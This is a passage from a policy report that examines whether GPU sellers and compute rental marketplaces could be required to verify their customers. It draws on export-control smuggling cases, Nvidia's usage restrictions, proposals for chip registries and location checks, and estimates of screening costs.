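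The main EU laws contain no such duty. The AI Act regulates those who develop, supply and use AI models and systems, and the NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies to secure their networks and report serious incidents. The Digital Services Act makes larger online marketplaces identify the businesses that sell to consumers through them, which could cover some GPU dealers but not their buyers. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations also cover security and don't require cloud companies to identify every user. Companies in the EU and Britain must follow local sanctions and export laws, so they may screen customers for the same reasons US companies do.

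### A hobbyist, a start-up and a student

If a hobbyist in Ohio buys a used A100 from a Texas reseller and runs it at home, neither needs a licence. The reseller does not have to check the buyer's identity document or ask about their plans. It only has to avoid dealing with a sanctioned person and take notice if the buyer mentions shipping the card abroad.

If the hobbyist lives in Germany, the reseller is exporting a controlled chip, but an A100 doesn't need a licence on grounds of destination. The reseller must file an electronic export declaration naming the recipient if the shipment is worth more than $2,500. If the hobbyist lives in Brazil, the reseller has needed a licence since 19 November, and many small sellers will probably stop shipping there.

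If a US start-up rents eight H100s from an American neocloud to fine-tune a model, the remote-access rule doesn't apply, because the start-up has no headquarters or parent company in a listed country. Renting 8,000 wouldn't change that. The neocloud still has to comply with sanctions law. If it also asks for company documents, it does so to protect itself against fraud or unpaid bills, or under its own safety policy. If the start-up had a Chinese parent and the GPUs were in Norway, the eight GPUs would count towards the data centre's total but use only about 1% of the threshold.

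Suppose a student in Beijing rents one RTX 4090 through a US marketplace from a host in Poland. The student isn't a company, and the card provides less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Using the card remotely isn't an export under the Bureau's long-standing position, so neither the marketplace nor the host needs a licence. Shipping the same card to the student would require a licence or the NAC exception.

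A US marketplace generally can't rent to anyone living in Iran without authorisation, however little computing power they want. An Iranian citizen who has settled in Canada could normally rent from it, because these restrictions depend mainly on where a person lives. Separate rules forbid US persons to knowingly support foreign weapons programmes or certain military intelligence agencies without a licence, whatever the size of the rental. A marketplace that knows only a renter's email address and payment card would rarely find out that the renter was doing such work.

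## Could sellers of new and used cards be made to screen their buyers?

Governments could make most sellers of data-centre accelerators screen their buyers, but not most sellers of gaming cards. Manufacturers, distributors and professional resellers of accelerators have few customers and charge high prices, so checking each customer would usually add less than 1% to the price. Shops could check people who buy gaming cards in bulk, but private owners probably sell millions of used cards a year, and no government could make them all screen their buyers.

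### From the factory to the classified ad

Nobody counts the sellers, so the numbers below are only rough indications of scale. The costs are planning estimates for confirming a person's identity, or a company's existence, address and owners.

| Point of sale | Sellers worldwide | What they usually know about the buyer | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | About 10 | Company, bank, past orders, often the planned data centre | $1,000–10,000 per company |
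| Board maker, server maker or distributor | 100–1,000 | Company records, credit history, past orders | $100–500 per company |
| Shop | 10,000–100,000 | Name on the payment, delivery address | $1–3 per person |
| Professional reseller | 500–5,000 | Company name, payment details, delivery address | $50–500 per company |
| Auction or marketplace site | 20–100 | Account, payment, delivery address, past purchases | $1–3 per person |
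| Private seller | Millions | A username, perhaps a face | No practical method |

Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all gaming GPUs, and Nvidia alone has about 90% of the desktop market. They sell mostly to board makers such as Asus and MSI, so they know which company received a batch of processors but not who ends up with the cards. They know much more about large buyers of accelerators. An order for 1,000 B200s costs about $35 million, so even a $10,000 investigation of the customer would add 0.03% to the cost.

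A seller can know its customer and still not be sure that the chips stay with that customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was long one of Nvidia's bigger customers. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US investigators have looked for more than a year into whether the company passed advanced chips to China, and that the Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the blacklisting. A manufacturer can therefore act much faster than a government, but it loses revenue by cutting off a customer.

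Later owners are a problem even when the first owner is legitimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States. Some of these companies had leased or sold their advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

Distributors often let the shops and dealers they supply pay later, so they already check those buyers' company records and credit histories. A law could also require distributors to confirm that a dealer really operates at its stated address, and to pass the same duty on to the dealer by contract, though compliance would be harder to verify with each further step down the supply chain.

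Checking every customer in a shop would cost little compared with the value of the cards sold. At $2 per card, screening the buyers of all 44.8 million cards shipped in 2025 would have cost about $90 million, or 0.3% of the cards' value at an average price of $730. If each check took three minutes, buyers would have spent a total of 2.2 million hours being screened.

A shop that checked buyers' names would have almost nothing to compare them with. Governments publish lists of sanctioned people, but there is no list of people who shouldn't train an AI model. Asking what the card is for wouldn't help, because a dishonest buyer could lie. The main benefit would be a more reliable record for investigators.

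The number of cards a customer buys is a better signal, because few gamers need more than one or two. A shop could ask for identification from anyone who buys, say, four cards within 30 days. Many shops limited customers to one card each during the shortage of 2020–2022, so they can count purchases, although resellers still bought many cards.

US law already requires shops to screen buyers of cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which is also an ingredient of methamphetamine. Since 2006 they have had to ask for photo identification and record the sale, and buyers face daily and monthly limits. The number of small illegal methamphetamine laboratories fell sharply, then rose again from about 2008 as groups split purchases among their members, while Mexican suppliers served most of the market. Similar limits on gaming cards would probably slow bulk buying and make it more conspicuous, but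 not prevent it. They would miss the smallest developers, since two 24 GB cards are enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model.

Professional resellers of data-centre equipment are the most promising place to add a check. Even at the low estimate given earlier, the secondhand flow equals about 20,000 eight-GPU A100 servers a year. The GPUs in one server sell for $56,000 to $76,000 at the prices Compute Exchange quotes. A $200 check on each server would add about 0.3% to that price, or about $4 million a year across the whole trade. Some dealers and trading venues already identify their buyers for commercial reasons.

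There are few auction sites, and each can see one buyer's purchases from many sellers, which no individual seller can. Classified-ad sites see less, because the buyer often collects the card in person and pays in cash.

If one in twenty of the world's 115 million recent gaming cards changes hands each year, there are nearly six million sales annually. A private seller could ask to see an identity document, but would struggle to recognise a forgery and would have nowhere safe to keep a copy. Inspectors couldn't visit millions of homes to check. Screening by the seller is therefore impractical for private sales, and it makes little sense even for shops selling single gaming cards.

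### How resellers behave under a ban

The closest evidence on whether resellers would obey a screening law comes from US export controls, which forbid unlicensed sales of advanced chips to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged since November 2025, in four cases involving roughly $974 million. That total is rough because it mixes the value of goods with wire payments. The table also includes a fifth case, from August 2025.

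| Company involved | Alleged or admitted quantity | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | More than 200 H100s bought, plus RTX 4090s exported | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or attempted | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Charges filed, November 2025 |
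| Super Micro, California (not a defendant) | $510 million of servers sent on to China | One of three defendants pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, had acknowledged in writing that the chips needed an export licence. The company had been inactive since 2014 and operated from a vacant office, yet its first deal was worth $10.8 million. About $50 million of chips reached China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and that authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation.

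ALX Solutions opened shortly after the first chip controls began. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, it allegedly sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. ALX bought its H100s from the server maker Super Micro and allegedly made false declarations that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. The Sun Malaysia reports that one of those customers didn't exist at the address on a $28.5 million invoice.

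A signed declaration isn't enough when the profit is large, even with a possible prison sentence of ten or twenty years. But some of these buyers would have looked doubtful to anyone who visited the office or compared the payer with the stated customer. These signs are easier to notice afterwards, with bank records in hand, but a supplier handling a deal worth millions could afford to check for them.

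Checks fail in a different way when people inside the supplier are part of the scheme. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a contractor and a third person with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports. The contractor pleaded guilty, the co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large. The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

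In the newest case, the owner of Earthmade Computer allegedly exported servers without licences in 2023 and 2024 (CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026)). The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October 2026, three years after the alleged exports began.

Prosecutors probably see only a minority of the trade. At roughly $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, $974 million amounts to about 28,000 GPUs over several years. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national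 security*).

These cases may make resellers look less law-abiding than they would be under a domestic screening rule. Export controls block sales to a whole country of eager buyers, who will pay extra to anyone willing to break the law. Under a domestic rule, a dealer who turned away an unverified customer could sell the same server to a verified one at about the same price. But the penalties for skipping an identity check would presumably be lighter than those for smuggling, and small sales would be harder to notice. The two stopped shipments whose size is public contained 32 and 50 chips, while a small developer may need only eight.

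### An open trade on the other side

In practice, American export law doesn't bind a shop in Shenzhen. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), first published as a video that August, reporters from Gamers Nexus, a website that normally reviews PC parts, spent about three weeks travelling through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. They met middlemen who matched buyers with suppliers, a professor who insisted that a stock of now-controlled GPUs had been legally obtained, and users who explained why they wanted the chips. Several people used the same Chinese idiom for turning a blind eye. The website concluded that people in China see what Americans call a black market as an ordinary one.

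The website values the trade at billions of dollars a year but shows no calculation. Its reporting best shows how openly people trade. The people it interviewed were willing to talk, so they may not represent larger or more secretive dealers.

It also visited independent repair shops, which salvage processors from dead boards and sometimes rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. The shops treat controlled GPUs like any other repair. Their work keeps old chips in use for longer than a manufacturer would expect. Because a salvaged processor can end up on a different board, a record tied to the original circuit board can't reliably be used to trace it.

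A screening law in one country would face the same limit. It could govern dealers there, but once a card left the country, its sellers would have no duty to screen buyers.

### What Nvidia has tried

Nvidia has tried to control how people use gaming cards without finding out who the buyers are. Late in 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, to forbid use in data centres except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said it did this because it hadn't designed the cards for constant use in dense racks, and that it didn't intend to stop research projects smaller than a data centre. The clause also protected sales of accelerators that cost several times as much.

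The clause has had a limited effect. Hyperscalers, which depend on Nvidia for supplies, rent out accelerators and professional cards but almost never GeForce cards. But Vast, Runpod and Salad rent out gaming cards openly, and there seems to be no public record of Nvidia suing any of their hosts. The licence also didn't define "data centre", so it is arguable whether a rack in a garage counts as one.

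The clause does have a legal advantage over a check at the shop, though. It applies even to secondhand buyers whom no seller has screened, because every new owner needs the driver. Nvidia could attach other conditions to the same download, but it would still have to detect violations.

In February 2021 Nvidia tried a technical restriction. Gamers couldn't find cards because Ethereum miners were buying them, so Nvidia made the new RTX 3060 detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. In March it accidentally released a test version of the driver that removed the limit. In May it extended an improved limiter to other new models. Mining software had recovered about 70% of the full speed by August, and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using miners four months later, and Nvidia then removed the limiter.

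The limiter lasted about a year, in weakened form, against many people who earned money by defeating it. During that time it may have steered some miners to other cards. The fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 makes it impossible to isolate the limiter's effect on card prices.

A limiter for AI training would be harder to design, because games now use small neural networks to sharpen images and generate frames, and these networks use the same multiplications and additions as training. A limiter designed to detect only long training jobs could restrict video editing or scientific work by mistake, and a small change to the training software might evade it.

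Permanently slowing one type of calculation has worked better. In the usual 16-bit training mode, the RTX 4090 reaches 165 teraFLOPS, while Nvidia's L40S, a professional card built on the same chip design, reaches 362. Most of the difference comes from a deliberate restriction on gaming cards, and nobody has published a way to undo it. The restriction slows training for every buyer, including students, but shops don't have to check anyone. It has no effect on cards sold without it.

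### Turning a seller law round

The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, already makes online marketplaces verify the identities of sellers, but not of buyers. It covers sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 of revenue within 12 months. The marketplace must collect and verify the seller's bank account, tax number and contact details, and must suspend sellers who don't comply. Sellers with at least $20,000 of annual revenue must also disclose their identity to buyers. Violations can cost the marketplace more than $50,000 each. Congress passed the law to make it harder to sell stolen and counterfeit goods.

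Even for sellers, the definition barely covers used GPUs. Sales count toward the 200 only if the goods are new or unused consumer products, and an A100 almost certainly isn't a consumer product. A dealer who sells 9,600 used accelerators as one lot doesn't qualify under any part of the definition.

One amendment could therefore make marketplaces verify anyone who lists a controlled chip, new or used, from their first sale. That would give regulators a list of dealers to inspect. A similar rule for buyers could define a high-volume buyer, for example as someone who buys eight controlled chips or 20 gaming cards in a year. The marketplace would have to verify buyers who reached that level before releasing their next order. It already has their purchase history and runs a verification system for sellers.

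Losing an account hurts a seller more than a buyer, because a seller wants many customers and builds a reputation under one name. A buyer can move to another site with little loss, and each site counts only its own sales. A rule for buyers would also need to keep their details private, whereas the original law is partly meant to make sellers' details public.

Courts are unlikely to create a duty to screen buyers on their own. They have mostly considered whether marketplaces are liable when a product injures someone. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon liable for a laptop battery from an outside seller, because Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2021, in a case about a child who swallowed a remote control's battery, because Amazon had never owned the remote. A site like eBay usually doesn't handle the goods.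 In 2024 a federal court in New York dismissed a Justice Department suit against eBay over outside sellers' listings for devices that defeat vehicle emission controls. The court relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

A specific statute would have a better chance. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred home-rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The sites invoked Section 230, but the court found that the ordinance regulated bookings, not listings. A law against completing a GPU sale before checking the buyer would resemble that ordinance. None of these cases concerned chips, so the comparison may not hold.

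### Following the chip instead of the buyer

A chip registry would record who owns each chip, much as governments record the owners of cars. The manufacturer would record the first buyer under a permanent identifier in the processor, and each owner would report any sale. Because a few hyperscalers own most data-centre chips, most entries would rarely change. A used-server dealer could look up a chip before buying it, and investigators could find its last registered owner.

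An owner could still sell without reporting the sale. A stricter system could require the chip to receive a signed permit at regular intervals to keep working, and withhold the permit if the ownership record had a gap. Machines that stay offline for security could load the permit from a file. But this would create a lot of power just to track used servers. Whoever issued the permits could also shut down hospitals, laboratories or a foreign country's computers, and a stolen signing key would be dangerous.

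A location check tests where a chip is without knowing who owns it. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal travelled through optical fibre. A slow connection can only make the chip look farther away than it is. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its newer data-centre chips.

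The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make a check of this general kind compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose between technical location checks and physical measures such as periodic audits. Another rule would require reports when a mechanism failed or someone tampered with it.

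Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits give owners time to prepare and that the deadlines are too long for a fast-moving technology. Rehman recommends inspections at short notice instead. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might arrive four years after enactment. The same bill would let the department keep a record, in effect a registry, of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants this to be compulsory.

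The Chip Security Act is not yet law. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators were then considering whether to include the Act in the final text, which Rehman expected in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

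Even if Congress passes the act, it would do little about small developers in the United States, because it applies to exported chips. A chip in Ohio would pass a location check whether its owner was a university or a criminal. A domestic registry would help more, but the act doesn't create one.

### Should gaming cards be exempt?

The case for leaving gaming cards out of any screening law is that including them would bring little benefit and inconvenience tens of millions of gamers a year. No government could recall the millions of cards already sold, so a developer who wanted to avoid the checks on new cards could buy a used one. Each card also has little computing power, and pooling cards over the internet hasn't come close to matching the computing power used for frontier AI.

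That case is strong for today's cards, but it depends partly on gaming cards remaining weak. Between October 2022 and January 2025, the speed of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by only 27%, or about 11% a year, and its memory grew from 24 to 32 GB. At that pace, the best gaming card would match an H100 in 8-bit operations in about 2033 and in the usual training mode in about 2039. The memory shortage could delay this, but a manufacturer could also move faster, since the technology already exists. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card from 2025 that uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090, has 96 GB of memory, more than an H100, and fits in an ordinary PC.

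Better algorithms matter more than faster cards. The top card became 27% faster over 27 months. If better algorithms continue to have the effect of doubling compute every nine months, that amounts to an eightfold increase over the same length of time. This supports the worry that a single gaming card will eventually be enough for something dangerous. But it weakens the case for screening new buyers, because better algorithms also run on the cards people already own.

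A sensible exemption would depend on what a card can do, not on whether its maker calls it a gaming card. Lawmakers could exempt cards with less than 48 GB of memory and no fast link to other GPUs, and review the limits every two years. This would exempt the RTX 5090 but not the RTX PRO 6000. An RTX 4090 that a workshop has converted to 48 GB would be harder to handle, because the retailer would have sold it as an exempt card and only the workshop could screen the next buyer.

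## Could rental marketplaces be made to screen their renters?

Governments could make most rental marketplaces check who their renters are. The large ones are ordinary companies with bank accounts, and an automated check costs a few dollars per person at most. But most proposals for checking customers would cover only those who rent thousands of times more computing power than a small developer does. A check would also reveal little about what a renter does with the machine.

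### The proposals and their thresholds

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a customer check borrowed from banking. US cloud companies would identify any customer whose total use approached the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider would add up the chip-hours it already records for billing, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

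The check would resemble the ones banks run on their customers. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, identity details for anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company, and a short description of what it would use the computing power for. The provider would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

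Egan and Heim deliberately set a high threshold. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so anyone affected could afford to comply. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 200 years to reach the threshold. The scheme would miss smaller models that could help with chemical weapons or hacking, and they left those to other safeguards. They also suggested a lighter check for all cloud customers, the only part of their plan that would affect someone renting a few GPUs.

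In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies should identify customers and also protect models from theft, keep records of use, check developers' statements against those records, and cut off customers who broke the rules. American developers would face the same checks as foreign ones. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, taken from President Biden's revoked executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's usual training speed, about 38,000 would be enough, while eight would need 1,000 years.

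Later proposals have stayed at this scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes customer checks in a plan for pausing dangerous AI training worldwide. Its example thresholds are 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP a second for a cluster. Eight H100s reach less than 0.01% of the cluster threshold.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal is different because its identity checks have no minimum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make every US company that rents out computing infrastructure verify its foreign customers, even those on free trials. The company would collect the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses of every customer, including Americans, but would have to verify only foreign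 customers and the foreign owners of corporate customers. It could choose its own method, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

The definition covers any service that provides processing power and lets customers run software of their choice, including Vast and Runpod. Vast would have to verify a Canadian student who rented one RTX 4090 for an hour, but not an American student who rented eight H100s for a month. Foreign marketplaces would be exempt unless they resold American capacity. In that case, their US supplier would have to require them to run the same checks and stop supplying them within 30 days if they didn't.

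The proposal would also require companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Neither this requirement nor the identity checks are in force. The reporting requirement was based on the revoked Biden order, while the identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021.

U.S. export law currently covers moving a chip but not using it remotely. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department also control a foreign person's use of a chip over a network if it decided that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. That committee also has a Senate version, which David McCormick introduced in December 2025 (wtfvote.us' *Remote Access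 Security Act* tracks its progress).

Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting foreign access to controlled items without a licence, but the bill's effect would depend on which uses the department chose to control. The bill sets no compute threshold and does not require identity checks. Its text would allow a rule covering small rentals, though nothing suggests that the department plans one. The definition of remote access includes negligent access, which would give platforms a reason to find out who their renters are.

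A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would protect companies that report but would not require them to look for misuse.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Threshold | Status | Covers a renter of one to eight GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | All customers of US providers | Compute used to train GPT-4 | Research proposal | No, except under the optional lighter check |
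| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Foreign and American AI developers | 10^26 FLOP | Research proposal | No |
| Commerce Department, 2024 | Foreign customers of US providers | None for identity checks | Not in force | Yes, if the renter is foreign |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of chips under US jurisdiction | None | Passed the House, pending in the Senate | Only if the department writes such a rule |

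The remote-access rule of November 2026, with its threshold of about 758 H100s, doesn't cover such a renter either.

### Objections to checking every foreign customer

The Commerce Department published an outline of its plan in September 2021 and responded in the 2024 text to the 21 comments it received. Many commenters supported record keeping, but most worried about the cost.

The department replied that each company could design its own procedures to suit its size and risks. American resellers could adopt their supplier's procedures, and companies with good security practices could apply for an exemption. The department refused to exempt small companies as a group, because attackers could use an unregulated small provider to reach the wider network.

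The department estimated that all of this would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies resell cloud services. The department assumed 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one. Checking an account would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39.

Those figures fit a conventional cloud company better than a marketplace. The department assumed that each company would have to check at most 1,000 new accounts a year, at a cost of about $39,000. Runpod gained roughly 300,000 developers between May 2024 and late 2025. If half were foreign, checking them by hand would have cost about $3.9 million a year. That is 100 times the department's highest estimate for one company, so a marketplace would have to automate the checks.

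Commenters asked whether the checks would be compatible with European and Californian data-protection law. The department believed they would, because those laws either don't protect the information or allow exceptions for this kind of use. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary. Even if the law allowed a marketplace with a few dozen employees to collect the data, the marketplace would still run the risk of having it stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor.

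Commenters also expected American companies to lose customers to foreign rivals. They were especially concerned about "special measures", under which the department could restrict accounts for customers from an entire country. The department promised to consider competitive harm before using them, but its cost estimate covers only staff time, not the loss of customers. This objection is stronger for marketplaces than for hyperscalers, whose customers often build their whole business around one company's software. Someone with a container and a small model can move to another marketplace in an afternoon. The 2026 shortage weakens the objection for now, since a renter who leaves may not find an available machine elsewhere.

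Some commenters thought that malicious customers would get around the checks. The department offered little in reply beyond requiring companies to report each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which a US government advisory committee also doubted that checking all foreign customers would do much against cyberattacks. They limited their own proposal to the largest AI developers, partly to avoid such problems.

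### What a check can reveal

A marketplace can learn a renter's stated identity, source of payment and volume of use. Volume is the best evidence of the three. Heim and colleagues found that customers can falsify much of their personal information but can hardly alter the billing record of which GPUs they used and for how long. A provider can use volume to find someone who rents 10,000 GPUs, but can learn almost nothing from it about someone who rents one.

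A renter's purpose is much harder to establish. Suppose two people each fine-tune the same eight-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, one using legal contracts and the other instructions for fraud. The GPUs do the same number of operations, use the same memory and draw the same power, because only the text differs. Cloud companies normally promise not to read their customers' code and data. A marketplace can ask what a job is for, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that it would struggle to verify the answer.

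Software can classify some jobs by their technical patterns. In research that Heim and colleagues describe, classifiers used measurements from more than 3,000 GPU jobs to distinguish ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. Such classifiers could tell an image model from a language model but couldn't reveal what the language model was learning to write.

Even a detector of harmful jobs with the same accuracy would be little use to a marketplace. If ten of 100,000 rentals were harmful, the detector would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. A hyperscaler looking for frontier training runs can avoid this problem by examining only its few largest customers.

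Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. Some data-centre chips, including the H100, can run a job in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read. The customer could then prove a chosen fact about the job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the data. These methods are not yet proven in everyday use, and gaming cards lack the hardware for them. The renter would also have to cooperate, and the platform would need to know which fact to ask for.

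Identity checks can fail too. Someone may present false documents or rent through a company to conceal who they are, a verified customer may sublet the machine, and a developer may spread a large job over several providers. Banks have dealt with similar problems for decades. When the United States made them report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones to avoid being reported, and Congress eventually made that a crime.

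Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customer records to find people who spread their use across providers. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, but cryptographic methods let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim were counting on a US law that would make companies report who controls them to identify hidden owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

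A small developer is under almost every threshold, so it doesn't need to split up a job to stay under them. Subletting is a bigger problem for a marketplace, and it already happens with rented clusters.

Verified identities would still help. A platform could compare renters with sanctions lists, and a person it banned couldn't return with just a new email address. An investigator who traced an attack to a rented GPU would have a name to start from, though that name might be stolen. The risk of being traced may also deter some people, though probably not the most determined.

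### The cost of a check on a ten-dollar rental

Vast keeps $2.50 of a $10 rental, which buys about ten and a half hours on an RTX 4090 at May's median price. An automated check costing $1–3 would take 40% to 120% of that $2.50. If a check cost $39, the Commerce Department's figure, Vast would need 16 such rentals to recover the cost of checking one customer.

However, the platform has to check each customer only once. Someone who spends $10 a month for a year brings Vast $30, and a $2 check would take 7% of that. The check is more expensive relative to revenue for people who use the service only once. The fine-tuning job described earlier costs about $2.17, so a $2 check would nearly double the price for a customer who wanted nothing else.

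A platform could delay the check until a customer had spent, say, $50, which would spare most people who are only trying out the service. But any spending limit that exempts casual customers will also exempt a good deal of serious fine-tuning. For $50, a customer can rent an RTX 4090 for 53 hours, enough to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model on about 230 million tokens.

The total bill would be modest. Runpod and Vast claim about 520,000 users between them, so checking everyone at $2 each would cost about $1 million. By comparison, renters pay about $250 million a year if all the marketplaces together have 60,000 GPUs, each rented half the time at $0.94 an hour.

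Marketplaces would probably lose more money from customers abandoning sign-up than they would spend on the checks. If the marketplaces lost 5% of their business, renters would spend about $12 million less each year. A platform that introduced checks on its own would lose that business to competitors, so each platform has a good reason not to go first. A law that applied to all of them would reduce the loss, because customers would have fewer places to rent without being checked.

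### Pressure through the supply of chips

Nvidia can put pressure on rental companies without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring data-centre GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software verifies where the chips are and that they are the ones Nvidia sold. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

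Nvidia also reportedly requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates GPUs to them, according to an article in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published a requirement to list customers.

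Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that some companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's GPUs.

These demands work because the neoclouds badly want Nvidia's GPUs. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. The executive also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

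By contrast, a host with eight RTX 4090s isn't waiting for an allocation, because it bought the cards from a shop or a stranger and can buy more the same way. Fleet Intelligence is for data-centre GPUs, so it doesn't cover those cards. The owner of a used A100 could install it, but if the owner refused, Nvidia would have no new order to withhold.

The pressure may even add to the supply of GPUs outside Nvidia's control. Faisal reports that thousands of B300s intended for data centres with Chinese customers have reached the resale market since the government announced the November rule. Nvidia will have leverage over their next owners only if those owners want something else from the company.

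Fleet Intelligence also wouldn't help screen small renters, because it can confirm that a GPU is in Oslo but not who is using it from elsewhere. A customer list would help more, but it seems intended to identify companies that need a lot of capacity. If a neocloud offers its spare GPUs through Vast, its list might name only Vast. Nvidia could make its supply to the neocloud conditional on Vast checking its renters. That would extend screening to some of the newest machines on Vast without legislation, though there is no report of Nvidia asking for it.

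A private company that does this work isn't accountable as a regulator is. A neocloud that Nvidia turns down has no formal appeal, and Nvidia learns in detail who buys computing power from its customers. Nvidia can also change its conditions whenever its interests change. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the government's remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but such a statute wouldn't govern the company's own conditions.

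### A company, a host and a network without an operator

A law on screening has to name somebody who must do it. The table compares the candidates.

| | Company that runs a marketplace | Independent host | Blockchain network without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be fined | The company | The host, if the authorities can find it | Hosts, and firms that run websites for using the network |
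| Who would do the check | The company or a contractor, at sign-up | The host, with no staff for it | Each website or host, for its own customers |
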